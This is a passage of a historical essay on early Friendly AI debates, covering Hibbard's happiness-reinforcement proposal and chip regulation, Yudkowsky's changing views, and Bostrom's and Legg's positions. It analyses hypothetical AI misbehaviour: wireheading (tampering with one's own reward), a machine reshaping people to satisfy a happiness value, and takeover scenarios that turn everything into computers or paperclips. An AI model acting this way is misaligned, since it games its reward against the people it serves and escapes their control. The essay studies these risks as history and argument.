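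Goertzel still offered no guarantee and wanted to shape an AI through its early experience. A chapter heading from a later debate, Shapira's *dr ben goertzel vs liron shapira*, sums up his approach as "Alignment Is Just Good Parenting", where alignment means getting an AI to want what people want. His opposition to proof had hardened by May 2024, when he called provably safe AGI "Potentially a Very Dangerous Concept" in the title of a post in his newsletter, *Eurykosmotron*.

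He still feared human misuse of AI. He worried that AI would destroy jobs faster than new ones appeared, that poor countries would be unable to support the unemployed, and that terrorism and repression would follow. He thought an early AGI that grew up in such a world might turn out badly. He also thought frightening people about extinction would make things worse, by driving development underground or handing it to a small elite.

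Goertzel's remedy was to spread control among thousands or millions of contributors, which he considered safer for much the same reasons that open-source software often is. In 2000 he had rejected a global authority as unworkable, but in 2010 and 2012 he had at least considered an AGI Nanny. Many contributors may well catch more mistakes and keep one narrow interest from setting the goals. But they cannot stop somebody from taking a copy of the system and changing its goals in private, a danger that he and Pitt had acknowledged.

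One commenter objected that Goertzel had overstated the book's thesis. Yudkowsky and Soares predict disaster if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current technologies", but they do not call beneficial AGI impossible. This leaves more room for agreement than Goertzel's reply suggests. He too thought large language models had the wrong architecture for human-level AGI, and he was building a very different system, Hyperon, designed for reflection and moral agency. But he would still have to show that Hyperon's values would last.

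Goertzel's views changed most on how intelligence relates to values. In 2000 he saw little relation between the intelligence of a society's members and how good the society was. By 2010 he thought intelligence might bring some empathy, and in 2025 he wrote of a "deep intertwining between intelligence and values". He granted that a brilliant mind could in theory have stupid values, but he thought in practice certain kinds of minds develop certain kinds of values. His evidence was that mammals are generally more intelligent than reptiles and show more compassion, and that humans extend their compassion more widely than most other mammals. He also took the success of training in language models as a hint that machines can learn values.

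The comparison among animals has the same weakness as Hall's argument from human progress, since compassion may come from evolutionary history more than from intelligence. Goertzel himself said in 2002 that evolution made mammals value their young because the young need care. Humans' wider compassion also hasn't done much for the animals they eat, and Goertzel hoped in 2002 that AGIs would not come to feel about people the way most people feel about cows and sheep.

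## Bill Hibbard's case for learned values and public regulation

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, agreed with Yudkowsky that a superintelligent machine's values would determine whether people were safe. Like Goertzel, he expected machines to learn from contact with people and feared what powerful humans would do with those machines. But he rejected the Singularity Institute's method and wanted elected governments to make the final decision about what the machines should value.

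Hibbard worked on scientific data visualization and first published on AI in a computer graphics magazine. *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001) predicted intelligent machines within about 100 years. Hibbard thought laws like Isaac Asimov's, which forbid robots to harm people, would always be ambiguous, and worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He proposed instead to give the machines an emotion, unconditional love for all humans.

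1. Relatively simple machines learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language.
2. Engineers hard-wire the result into more complex machines as their innate values, so that a happy person rewards the machine and an unhappy one punishes it.
3. These machines also learn to predict people's future happiness, and the predictions become values too.

Hibbard foresaw some of the problems with maximizing happiness. He warned against simply maximizing the average because, if nine people score 8 for happiness and one scores 1, the average rises from 7.3 to 8 when the unhappy person dies. His model was a mother who attends to whichever child needs her. He also wanted the machines to have no self-interested values. He expected voters to approve a law requiring all this, as they approve of safety rules for cars.

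SL4 subscribers discussed these ideas in October 2002, after Goertzel posted four claims from Hibbard's new book. James Rogers called one of the claims nonsensical but agreed that human happiness was a much smarter guide for a learning machine than a copy of animal emotions.

### Four objections to the guidelines

On 9 May 2003 Hibbard sent a critique of the institute's guidelines and of *Creating Friendly AI* to SL4 and an AGI mailing list. The book had predicted that any regulations Congress passed would be unworkable. It relied instead on the most advanced projects having the brightest researchers, who would be most likely to get Friendliness right. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) answered that the danger of trusting individuals' good intentions was clear from history.

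Hibbard also doubted that researchers would choose the AIs' values. He expected individuals, many of them well-meaning, to make the breakthroughs, but he expected the most powerful AIs to run on computers that cost $5 billion, not $5,000. The owners would set the values, with corporations seeking profit and governments seeking political or military power. They could hire the researchers, buy their work or seize it. He argued that only a strong public movement could get a government to make these owners protect everyone's interests, through an agency that monitored AI development and enforced rules.

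His next two objections were technical, but he drew the same political lesson from them. The guidelines used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without a rigorous standard. The book's definition of Friendliness required the AI to know most humans well enough to distinguish what all people share, what varies among them, and what belongs to individual personality. No AI could do that before it became superintelligent, and the book left programmers to choose the values that would guide its learning until then. Hibbard thought wealthy organizations would set the standards and choose the values to suit themselves.

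Finally, he objected that the book modeled intelligence as Bayesian reasoning, which revises probabilities as evidence arrives. He thought reasoning grows out of sensory experience and learning, and that an analysis of safe AI needs a fuller model of intelligence.

Durant Schoon, a subscriber, defended the institute on 14 May. He wanted an AI to understand why its values were good, so that it could reconstruct them if somebody tampered with them. Hibbard replied two days later that values can only be derived from other values. An AI that judges its values to be good must already have some standard for judging, and the institute had left that standard vague. Yudkowsky had made much the same argument in 2000 against people who expected an AI to be friendly by itself, asking how a love of diversity would get into its source code.

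### "There is nothing to fight over"

Yudkowsky answered for the institute within a day and conceded much of the technical criticism. He called the book "confessedly incomplete" and agreed it was alarming that he did not have the full specification. He also accepted that a theory of Friendly AI is unfinished without an account of how to teach the AI. But he defended Bayesian reasoning, comparing the search for an alternative to building a perpetual motion machine. Hibbard said he had called Bayesian reasoning insufficient, not wrong.

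Yudkowsky conceded nothing on politics. He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI chosen values could choose ones that fairly represented the whole species. He thought that someone who tried to build an AI for profit without that knowledge would get one that did something else and destroyed the world. People who fought over an AI's values were therefore "fighting over who gets to commit suicide". He found it hard to believe that a person who had mastered the skill would use it for anything "so small and mean".

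The point about suicide is a good one, because arguing over where to direct an AI is a distraction if nobody can direct it. But the rest of the argument assumes that people skilled enough to build a fair AI will want to. Yudkowsky had argued for years that ability does not determine goals, yet here he expected skill to make humans decent. Skilled people also work for employers, as Hibbard had originally complained.

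Yudkowsky then listed six assumptions that he thought Hibbard's politics required, and rejected them all. Among them were that AIs are merely tools, that no AI will improve itself rapidly, that AI morality is easy, and that government workers can look at a design and tell whether it is safe. Hibbard disowned several of these on 11 May. He said he had never called safe AI easy, and asked where the idea came from that he denied self-improvement. But he still defended government inspection, pointing out that government workers already regulate nuclear power.

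Nuclear inspectors, however, know what a safe reactor looks like. Yudkowsky said he could not write guidelines that would make an AI project safe unless its researchers understood enough to write them themselves. That is a serious problem for regulators, and equally for anyone who trusts private projects to regulate themselves.

### A law for learning machines

On 26 May Hibbard set out three choices for governments. They could prohibit AI, as Bill Joy wanted; leave it unregulated, as Hibbard said the institute and most of SL4 wanted; or allow and regulate it. He thought prohibition was impossible, because people would want the benefits and a ban would have to stop technological progress worldwide. He put the probability that unregulated AI would be unsafe at "close to 1.0", and he did not think a frightened public would leave it unregulated. That left regulation, which he called the best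 of a bad set of alternatives.

Hibbard thought regulation could wait. He expected real machine intelligence to be decades away and the Singularity to follow years or decades later, and he said that regulating the experiments of 2003 would do more harm than good. Goertzel thought this disagreement over the speed of takeoff was the key to the whole dispute.

Yudkowsky had argued against Leitl that restrictions hold back the careful projects first. Hibbard answered that outlaw projects would be slower, since they would have to hide their computers and designers, while lawful projects could draw on public money. The federal government was spending about $2.3 trillion a year, $0.4 trillion of it on defense, and he could imagine a safe AI project with a budget on a similar scale.

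The same day, Yudkowsky asked for one specific rule, detailed enough to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe Singularity. He said no advocate of AI regulation had yet met this challenge. Hibbard produced a draft on 29 May, whereas Leitl had offered no scenario for his ban.

His proposed rule would require any machine that learns and can perform at least N operations per second to have human happiness as its only initial reinforcement value. Experts in human behavior would train an algorithm to recognize happiness, much as in the 2001 column. He guessed that N should be 10¹⁵, a speed he hoped was too low to support intelligence far above the human level. Harmless learning programs that needed more speed could apply for exemptions.

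He proposed two ways to enforce it. In the strict version, only a government project modeled on the Manhattan Project could build such machines. In the milder version, private projects could get licenses, but inspectors would join their design teams and the designers would have to prove that they complied.

Hibbard's most practical idea was to regulate chips, because chip factories are few and hard to hide. Every chip above a certain power, perhaps N/1000 or 10¹² operations per second, would detect when it was part of a large cluster and stop working if there was no inspection certificate. Police would recruit informers, and treaties would set up an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy. He admitted that he had no practical experience of regulation or law enforcement, and listed events that could defeat the plan, including Novamente reaching human-level intelligence on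 only 10¹¹ operations per second and Saddam Hussein buying a million PlayStations.

This met the challenge better than Yudkowsky acknowledged, because officials can measure computing power without understanding minds. Hibbard expected chips to stall at around 10¹² operations per second, but a single AI chip in a data center can now perform about 10¹⁵ at low precision. His number is therefore outdated, though a regulator can revise it.

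The required value is a much weaker part of the draft. In a reply that Hibbard quoted the next day, Yudkowsky said a machine could satisfy it with a drug, "euphoride", or with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The machine would seem to work until it was powerful enough to replace people. He added that if he were inclined to pass regulations, he would prohibit Hibbard's design. He was being sarcastic, but a ban on a design known to be dangerous is a specific rule, and officials could enforce it without knowing how to build a safe AI.

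### The charge of contempt

Hibbard later added a note to his critique saying that the institute's side had shown contempt for democracy, based on contempt for the general public. This reminded him of debating Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s. He linked to two messages as evidence. On 21 May, Samantha Atkins wrote that the vast majority of Americans believed in demons, could not find Iraq on a map and barely understood simple algebra. On 29 May, Yudkowsky wrote, "There is no divine right of democracy". Yudkowsky thought Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew.

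The charge fits Atkins's message better than Yudkowsky's, because a committed democrat can doubt that legislators understand a technical problem. But in 2000 Atkins had wanted researchers to be more open with the public, and two extracts chosen by an opponent do not show what SL4's members as a whole thought.

Neither message addresses Hibbard's argument from consent. He held that people who respected humanity enough to want a safe Singularity for it should also ask for its consent. People without technical knowledge still have a right to be asked, just as a patient who can't do algebra has the right to refuse an operation.

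Hibbard had predicted that governments would build AIs to serve political and military power, yet in the strict version of his plan a government would run the only project. He relied on a public movement, like those for consumer safety and the environment, to keep that government honest, but such movements have often succeeded only after years of visible harm.

### Smiles and superintelligence

The technical dispute was about reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives a reward based on how good the result was, and learns to get more reward over time. A reward *t* steps away is usually multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. One of the main difficulties is credit assignment, which means working out which earlier actions led to a delayed reward. Hibbard thought that brains had evolved a model of the world to solve this problem, and that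 reasoning came from using the model.

He relied on such foresight to answer the objection about drugs. He argued that an intelligent machine would learn that drugs do not make people happy for long, and would connect happiness with family, friends, freedom and meaningful work. Suppose γ is 0.9. A drug that gives 10 units of happiness today and none afterward is worth 10, while an ordinary good life at 3 units a day is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. But a drug that gives 10 units every day is worth 100, so foresight does not protect people from a drug that keeps working.

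Robin Lee Powell made a similar objection on SL4 in June 2006, saying the machine would find people's pleasure centers and leave them switched on. Hibbard replied that nobody would recognize this as "long-term life satisfaction", and that the machine would share that judgment. Powell said he cared about what people say they want, whereas Hibbard's AI cared only about making them happy.

That month Yudkowsky circulated his draft chapter on AI and global risk, which used the 2001 column as an example of technical failure. He asked whether a network trained to recognize smiling human faces would also accept a tiny picture of a smiley-face. If it did, a superintelligence that took its values from that network might tile the galaxy with such pictures. In the published version, which *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* quotes, he answers yes.

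Hibbard objected on 5 June that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recognizer that was better than any human and would not mistake a molecular smiley for a person. He also complained that the chapter tied his idea to a failed army experiment with neural networks, although he had never proposed using neural networks. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a face.

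Yudkowsky later retold the army story in *Magical Categories*, though he said it might not be true. In the story, researchers trained a network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest, and it then classified 100 new photographs perfectly. But it did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests, because all the tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and the network had learned to recognize the weather.

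On 12 June 2006 Yudkowsky had explained why more intelligence would not help. Any machine can tell a smiley from a human face because the two images differ, but the images do not determine whether it puts both in the category it values, which is what matters. A black-and-white picture of 3 by 3 dots has 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns, and there are 2⁵¹² ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. If a teacher labels 100 patterns, 2⁴¹² of those ways, or about 10¹²⁴, still agree with every label. The learner must use its own method to choose among them, and it may not choose as the teacher would have.

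Hibbard answered on 15 June that reinforcement learning is a framework, not a particular algorithm, and counted evolution and the scientific method as examples of it. He argued that humans agree about categories well enough to understand each other. Nobody, for example, thinks a molecular smiley is a human. A machine rewarded for agreeing with humans would, in his view, learn to classify as they do.

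He was right that a superintelligence would know this, but his 2001 design did not use that knowledge. "Relatively simple machines" first learned to recognize happiness, and engineers then hard-wired the result. The later machine would still value whatever the simple ones had learned to classify as happiness, however intelligent it became. The smile example was therefore a fair criticism of the column.

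It was less fair to what Hibbard believed by 2006. In a 2004 paper he had proposed that the machine keep relearning how to recognize humans and their happiness. Its reward would be agreement from the people it currently recognized. On 7 June Hibbard explicitly rejected hard-wired recognition, though he kept human happiness as the value. He asked Yudkowsky to test a stronger version, in which the machine recognized emotions as well as any human and counted a dead person as maximally unhappy. Yudkowsky offered to add a footnote about the 2004 design but saw no important difference. He thought the machine could fill space with tiny speakers that chirped their approval if it classified them as human agreement. The new design is also circular, because the people who correct the machine's idea of a human are the ones it already recognizes as human.

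### The error Hibbard admitted

In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) conceded that a machine rewarded for people's long-term satisfaction would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He called this an example of a general problem with reinforcement learning that other researchers had described. He still maintained that the argument about smiley faces was wrong, but said it was now moot.

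Schoon had come close to this objection in 2003, when he warned of an invasion by tiny "bliss-bots" that altered brain chemistry, and so had Powell in 2006. Yudkowsky had also made it in *Magical Categories*, where he supposed that an AI had learned exactly which expressions Hibbard would call smiles, and predicted that it would wire people's faces into permanent smiles. So Yudkowsky was right about the main technical point, that a machine could satisfy Hibbard's chosen value in ways nobody wanted. The law proposed in the 2003 draft would have required that value in every powerful learning machine.

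Hibbard was right to say in 2003 that the standards in *Creating Friendly AI* were missing. In June 2006, Yudkowsky could not think offhand of any positive proposal in the paper that he would still call correct, except perhaps one standard piece of mathematics.

Hibbard later worked on the problem he had conceded. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent may do best by tampering with its own reward signal, which researchers call wireheading. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he defended an alternative in which the agent's values refer to its model of the world, so that it gains nothing by deceiving itself. According to the list of his writings in *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, his paper "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors" won the Singularity Institute's prize for the best AGI safety paper at the 2012 AGI conference. He became a research associate at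 the institute that December.

### Who would enforce it

Hibbard kept making his political case. In *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* (2006), he complained that an upcoming conference at Stanford had no speaker in favor of regulation. Later that day, in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2006), he asked whether the institute intended to build AI first and take over the world before governments could react and, if not, how anyone but a government would enforce its design.

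In his 2003 reply, Yudkowsky saw no chance of forcing someone to build a Friendly AI against their will, since it was hard enough to do on purpose. This is a strong objection to a law that prescribes an AI's values, but a weak one to a law that stops people from building dangerous machines, because complying with it is much easier.

He also did not answer Hibbard's concern about equality. Hibbard had pointed out in his 2001 column that the highest human IQ is only about twice the average, while the largest computer might have 10,000 or 100,000 times the power of an average one. *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2005) argued that people's roughly equal intelligence supports a social contract that has been moving toward equality, and that intelligent machines could reverse the trend. This could happen even if the machines did exactly what their owners wanted.

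A limit on computing power would miss a seed AI designed well enough to run on modest hardware. But Yudkowsky had also told Hibbard that the largest computers were the most dangerous, because people who did not understand what they were doing might use them to create an AI by brute force. Those people were unlikely to read the institute's guidelines, but Hibbard's inspectors could at least have found their computers.

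## The transhumanists who came to share the concern

Hibbard had never doubted that a machine's values mattered when he became a research associate of the Singularity Institute. Several of the best-known supporters of Friendly AI also had no opposing view to give up. A person could support Friendly AI by agreeing that somebody had to design an AI's goals, by endorsing the institute as the group to do it, or by giving the institute work or money. Hibbard supported it in the first way for more than a decade before he joined.

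The clearest reversal was Yudkowsky's own. In 1998 another subscriber proposed giving superintelligences a concern for human survival, and Yudkowsky argued against it.

### "Exactly the wrong answer"

The other subscriber was Nick Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics. Yudkowsky had argued that nobody knows what is objectively moral, so people should create a superintelligence that could find out. On 4 December 1998 Bostrom replied that everyone on the Extropians list knew it was wrong to torture innocent people for a little fun. If people already know some moral truths, he suggested, one might be that those now alive should get the chance to survive the Singularity. He was fairly sure it would be right to wait a year if that would greatly improve everyone's chances.

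Yudkowsky answered that if this was the moral thing to do, the superintelligences would see it for themselves. Bostrom was not convinced, because a mind can recognize what is good without being motivated to do it, and some very intelligent humans are very wicked. He wanted people to build strong moral drives into superintelligences, including a high value on human survival. He added that people would want these minds to be kind to humans "whether it's moral or not".

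On 6 December Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He asked what would happen if the programmers chose a wrong value, or if two values conflicted. An AI with a rigid definition of "human" might keep people alive forever but forbid them to upload their minds or even relieve their boredom. He wanted the AI to look for correct answers instead of starting with a particular set. He wrote that making sure superintelligences were kind to humans would be "[e]very bit as immoral as torturing little children to death".

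He called built-in values "coercions" and gave them a 1% chance of producing a paradise rather than extermination. Even that 1% depended on a ban on enhancing human intelligence. If people enhanced themselves, they would need lasting coercions too, which he thought would cut the odds to one in 10,000.

His worry about rigid definitions was sound, and in 2001 he was still trying to address it with an AI that would want to learn what Friendliness is. But he had no good reply to Bostrom's point about motivation. He wrote that he could only "hope and pray" that an AI would converge on the right answers, and admitted that if superintelligences weren't bound by morality, "we have a REAL problem".

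### From coercion to Friendliness

In March 1999, Yudkowsky was urging den Otter to help build an AI quickly. He said that between "ravenous goo" and a Power, he would take his chances on the Power's benevolence. He was still hoping that the AI would have good motives and had no plan for giving it them.

That September, den Otter wanted to upload himself and keep his selfish goals. Yudkowsky objected that if an uploaded human could keep any of his motives while becoming a Power, somebody could use the same pattern to make "a reliably benevolent Power". He thought emotions were leftovers from hunter-gatherer life, which any Power could discard, and that only logic might not be arbitrary. But anyone who came to believe that a motive could last would have a reason to design one.

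Yudkowsky seems to have come to believe it within six months. The Sysop he proposed in March 2000 would follow instructions about how to treat people, and he gave it at least a 30% chance of working. Neither that figure nor the earlier 1% was based on measurement, but they show a large change in 15 months. By September 2000 he was telling the list that somebody had to put Friendliness into an AI, although he still thought an objective morality, if one existed, would override the programmers.

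Yudkowsky's *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000) set out what supporters of the Singularity believed. He revised the document on 19 April 2001, the day after he announced the Friendly AI draft. In the revised version, he recalled once being sure that a superintelligence would be super-ethical. He still thought this "probably true", but he no longer claimed to know whether such ethics would take the form of kindness and love. He wrote, "Now, with the invention of Friendly AI, things have gotten a bit more complicated."

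Other parts of the document had hardly changed. He still wanted the Singularity as fast as possible, because a superintelligence, unlike a superweapon, could at least have a conscience. He also wrote that everyone might still share the goal of a "Shiva-Singularity", in which any superintelligence was certain to exterminate humanity, because dying to create something better was less pointless than dying of old age or in a nanowar. Some of this may date from the first version in January 2000, but he kept it in the later one.

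### What he remembered in 2008

Yudkowsky (2008) looked back on his early views in *Raised in Technophilia* and other blog posts that September. He did not fully trust his memory. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he wrote that he couldn't stand to read his old writing, that people who were there had already corrected him once, and that he was unsure of the order of events and even the year.

*The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* reconstructs an argument Yudkowsky made in 1997. He reasoned that if life has no meaning, every outcome is worth zero, so that possibility doesn't affect which choice is better. People should therefore act as if life has a meaning, and build a superintelligence to discover what it is. Suppose there is a 10% chance that life has meaning, and that if it does, building the AI is worth 50 and not building it is worth 20. The expected values are then 5 and 2. Building the AI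 has the higher expected value however small the chance of meaning is, as long as it isn't zero.

He dated his first doubt to 2000. According to *That Tiny Note of Discord*, it occurred to him that some people might prefer not to be killed even if life was meaningless. That preference makes the meaningless case, which he had dismissed, decisive in the calculation. If the AI would kill everyone in that case, and people count that as −100, the expected value of building it falls from 5 to 5 − 90 = −85.

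Yudkowsky remembered thinking especially of Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute and probably did not want to die. He felt that people who help out of altruism should be doing what they think they are doing. So he started work on a backup morality for the AI, and for the first time had to think about how to write one in code. He wrote in 2008 that his reasons for starting mattered far less than the practice he got from working out the details.

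Yudkowsky's account is candid, but the messages don't entirely support it. The thought that came to him in 2000 was the one Bostrom had put to him in December 1998, when he rejected it as immoral. He does not mention Bostrom in the account. The difference in 2000 may have been that the person who preferred not to die was now a particular person, to whom he owed something.

Yudkowsky's recollection is also hard to reconcile with the dates, because he proposed the Sysop four months before he and the Atkinses founded the institute. Either Brian Atkins was already supporting him, or Yudkowsky began thinking about instructions for an AI before he had the doubt he remembered.

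In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, Yudkowsky wrote that he had at first assumed any progress toward superintelligence was good "without a hint of danger". His own earlier writing contradicts this. In March 1999 he had called the way a superintelligence would treat people a coinflip. He knew that an AI might kill everyone, but he did not believe that its makers could prevent this by designing its goals, or that they had any right to.

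He also recalled that in 2001 he still treated Friendly AI as a contingency plan, for the unlikely event that life had no meaning. *The Singularitarian Principles* partly supports that memory, because he says there that he would choose a good future for humans if no objective morality existed. But he had written in early 2001 that Friendly AI had become his default assumption, so he may have changed his view more by then than he later remembered.

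By Yudkowsky's account in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, the change was complete in late 2002. The cause was a science fiction story he was trying to write, about a physical effect that forced a particular outcome. He already thought of natural selection and human intelligence as opposites, and the effect in the story gave him a third case to compare with them. He saw that all three were what he called optimization processes, which squeeze the future into a narrow part of what is possible.

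That definition doesn't require the process to judge whether its target is worth reaching. An AI uses a model to predict the outcomes of its actions and a function to rank those outcomes, and it steers toward whichever ranks highest. Yudkowsky then reexamined his 1997 design and concluded that it would have killed everyone for no purpose, turning everything it could reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use. Presumably an AI still searching for its purpose would collect whatever is useful for any purpose, and it would keep collecting forever if it never found one.

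Yudkowsky remembered not knowing until then whether a superintelligence could really turn everything into paperclips, but he could evidently describe the danger well before he fully believed in it. In September 2000 he told the Extropians that a superintelligence might use people for spare parts, and in the 2001 book he discussed a skeptic's example of an AI that converts the Solar System into computers to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics.

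A reader who commented on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* found one message that Yudkowsky wrote around the time of the realization the essay describes, but couldn't tell whether it came before or after. In the message, dated 9 December 2002, Yudkowsky said he would like to see research organizations pursue human intelligence enhancement, and he offered his own ideas to anyone with at least $100 million a year to spend. In 1998 he had told den Otter that enhanced humans would simply go on to build AIs, so by the end of 2002 he had become more sympathetic to enhancement.

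Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that, as a practical result, he had to stop and say he was not ready to write code. This fits the record well. In April 2001 he was begging for money to start programming, and in May 2003 he admitted to Hibbard that his own book was incomplete.

### Atkins, Porter and Drexler

Brian Atkins co-founded the institute, funded its start and defended it on both lists. He was already convinced when he argued with Finney in October 2000, and he is not known to have held a contrary view before then. If Yudkowsky's memory is right, concern for Atkins also helped persuade the project's main researcher to work on the AI's goals, though Atkins probably didn't intend this.

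Yudkowsky counted another subscriber, Mitchell Porter, among the few who saw the problem. This is secondhand evidence that Porter agreed with him, but it doesn't show that Porter had ever disagreed.

Drexler went further in public, letting the institute print his praise at the front of *Creating Friendly AI*. He wrote that with this book the institute had "begun to fill in" one of the largest gaps in people's idea of the future. This praised a start without endorsing supergoals or any other part of the design. He had held the concern since at least 1986, when he warned in his book *Engines of Creation* that thinking machines, like self-copying nanomachines, could threaten people and all life on Earth.

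### Bostrom's papers

Bostrom had wanted superintelligences to have moral drives since at least 1998, before the institute existed, so he did not get the idea from it. He put the concern in a form that philosophers could discuss. His paper "Existential Risks", published in 2002 in a journal that transhumanists had founded, defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. The paper listed a badly programmed superintelligence among these risks and gave the example of an AI that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns the Solar System into a calculating machine, killing the person who asked.

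Minsky had worried about nearly the same thing at the Foresight gathering in 2000, and the skeptic in Yudkowsky's book used the example too, so it was evidently circulating among these people before Bostrom published it.

Bostrom's 2003 paper "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence" says that a superintelligence's top goal should be friendliness, and gives the example of one whose top goal is instead to make paperclips. The friendliness proposal was close to Yudkowsky's design, and the paper cites his book. Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste", published the same year, argues that safety matters more than speed.

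Bostrom and Yudkowsky eventually wrote a draft chapter together for a Cambridge handbook, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2011), which discusses both how to keep AI safe as it approaches human intelligence and the moral status of the machines. In 1998 they had disagreed about whether it was permissible to make superintelligences kind to people, and Yudkowsky was the one who changed his position.

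### Shane Legg

Legg had worked for Goertzel at Webmind, so he knew the ambition to build general AI firsthand. In his 2006 post "Friendly AI is bunk", he attacked the idea of proving an AI friendly without claiming that AI was safe, though the title can make him look like an opponent who later changed sides.

Legg also made a practical objection in 2008, in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He told Yudkowsky that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He also argued that the institute was unlikely to finish first, because it was one small group among many and was attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. If it didn't finish first, he thought, its work was unlikely to affect the future of humanity. Yudkowsky replied that Friendliness was not a separate module that someone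 could add, writing that "'Do the right thing' is not a module, it is the AI."

Legg's point about being first assumes that no one would use a slower group's findings. A later commenter, Kingreaper, suggested that if one group solved Friendliness while another built the AI, they might be able to combine their work.

In 2010 Legg co-founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman to build general AI. In a Q&A published on LessWrong the next year, he called AI his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind. Asked how likely human extinction was soon after human-level AI arrived, he said maybe 5%, maybe 50%, and that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. In 2023 he signed a one-sentence public statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

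Legg agreed that the danger was serious and chose to build the technology anyway, which is consistent with his 2008 wish to make the first powerful AGI as safe as possible. Vladimir Nesov objected in the same comments that there is no point in building AGI sooner unless your plan leads to a good outcome. Carl Shulman thought it could be right to cut back on precautions to beat a more reckless rival, but that this reasoning goes wrong when people apply it in a biased way.

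Suppose a reckless rival's AI would give humanity a 10% chance of survival. If a developer hurries, he has a 50% chance of finishing first, and his AI would give humanity a 20% chance, so humanity's overall chance is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10% = 15%. If he is careful, his AI would give humanity a 60% chance, but he has only a 10% chance of finishing first, so the overall chance is still 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 10% = 15%. When the choice is this close, a developer who slightly overrates the safety of his hurried design will decide to hurry. Founding a company also adds a competitor, which may make everyone else hurry more.

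### What changed people's minds

Anders Sandberg also moved closer to the concern without withdrawing his criticism. He had attacked the Sysop, the proposed all-powerful guardian, in 2001, and he later spent years at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which Bostrom founded to study such risks.

| Person | Earlier view | Later view | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Making superintelligences kind to humans would be immoral (1998) | Somebody must design an AI's goals (2000); his own 1997 design would have killed everyone (2002) | Messages by Yudkowsky; *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* |
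| Nick Bostrom | Already wanted moral drives built in (1998) | Made the case in philosophy papers (2002, 2003) | Bostrom's messages and papers |
| Brian Atkins | No contrary view known | Co-founded and funded the institute (2000) | His messages; *That Tiny Note of Discord* |
| Mitchell Porter | No contrary view known | Saw the problem | Yudkowsky's word |
| Eric Drexler | Warned about thinking machines (1986) | Praised the institute's book (2001) | *Engines of Creation*; his endorsement |
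| Shane Legg | Nobody can prove a powerful AI friendly (2006) | AI is the century's greatest risk (2011) | His blog posts and the LessWrong exchange |
| Anders Sandberg | The Sysop is unworkable and undesirable (2001) | Worked on risks to humanity at Oxford | His messages and later career |

Only Yudkowsky clearly changed his mind about whether an AI's goals need to be designed, and it took more than argument to persuade him. Bostrom gave him good reasons in 1998, but he dismissed them. By his own account, he changed his view after he took on a duty to a friend and then spent two years on the technical problem.

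Yudkowsky claimed one success by argument. He wrote in 2008 that he had "sort-of-succeeded" in convincing an AGI developer that Friendliness mattered and that choosing the right fitness measure for an evolutionary algorithm wasn't enough to achieve it. According to Yudkowsky, the developer cried out that he had almost destroyed the world. Yudkowsky doesn't name him, so nobody can check what the developer did next.

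Personal connections may do more to explain who heard the arguments than who accepted them. Nearly everyone in the table was on the same mailing lists, worked at the same companies or attended the same conferences. But so did Hanson and Goertzel, who knew Yudkowsky for years and still disagreed with him.

Worry about nanotechnology accustomed people to the idea that an invention could end the human race, and Drexler came to worry about AI that way. For Yudkowsky, though, it was mainly a reason to build AI sooner. He recalled that even after accepting that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity, he believed that if humanity survived, the AI that followed would be too smart to go wrong. Leitl feared both technologies and concluded that nobody should build AI.

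### How many there were

Nobody seems to have counted the people who agreed. Sandberg thought in 2001 that only a very small group accepted the Sysop, but the Sysop was one part of the proposal, and plenty of people who rejected it still wanted an AI's goals to be designed.

The smallest figure is the five people who attended Yudkowsky's first public talk, at a Foresight Institute conference in about 2001, according to *The Sysop and the Cassandra*, a summary of a 2025 recollection by a writer called Axio. Yudkowsky proposed the Sysop, and the audience was amused and critical, so attendance did not imply support. This may be the talk that Minsky, a founder of AI research, heard in 2000. If so, Axio's date is slightly late and Minsky was one of the five.

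Few AI researchers were involved at the time. In an October 2000 message, Brian Atkins tried to list those who were thinking about Friendly AI. He began with Yudkowsky ("that's one"), then went on to Goertzel, whom Yudkowsky was trying to persuade, and Minsky, whom Yudkowsky had already given up on. Goertzel had read Yudkowsky's design paper, but the two were putting off a fuller discussion until each could read more of the other's work.

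## What divided them, and what later evidence shows

In 2000, members of the two lists had no machines on which to test their claims. Developers now have large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text, and use them as agents that write software and run experiments with little supervision. These systems are not the superintelligence that the members argued about, so they can't show what a superintelligence would do. But five of the disagreements depend partly on how people build AI and how it behaves after training, and evidence from 2025 and 2026 bears on those five.

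### Runaway improvement inside one project

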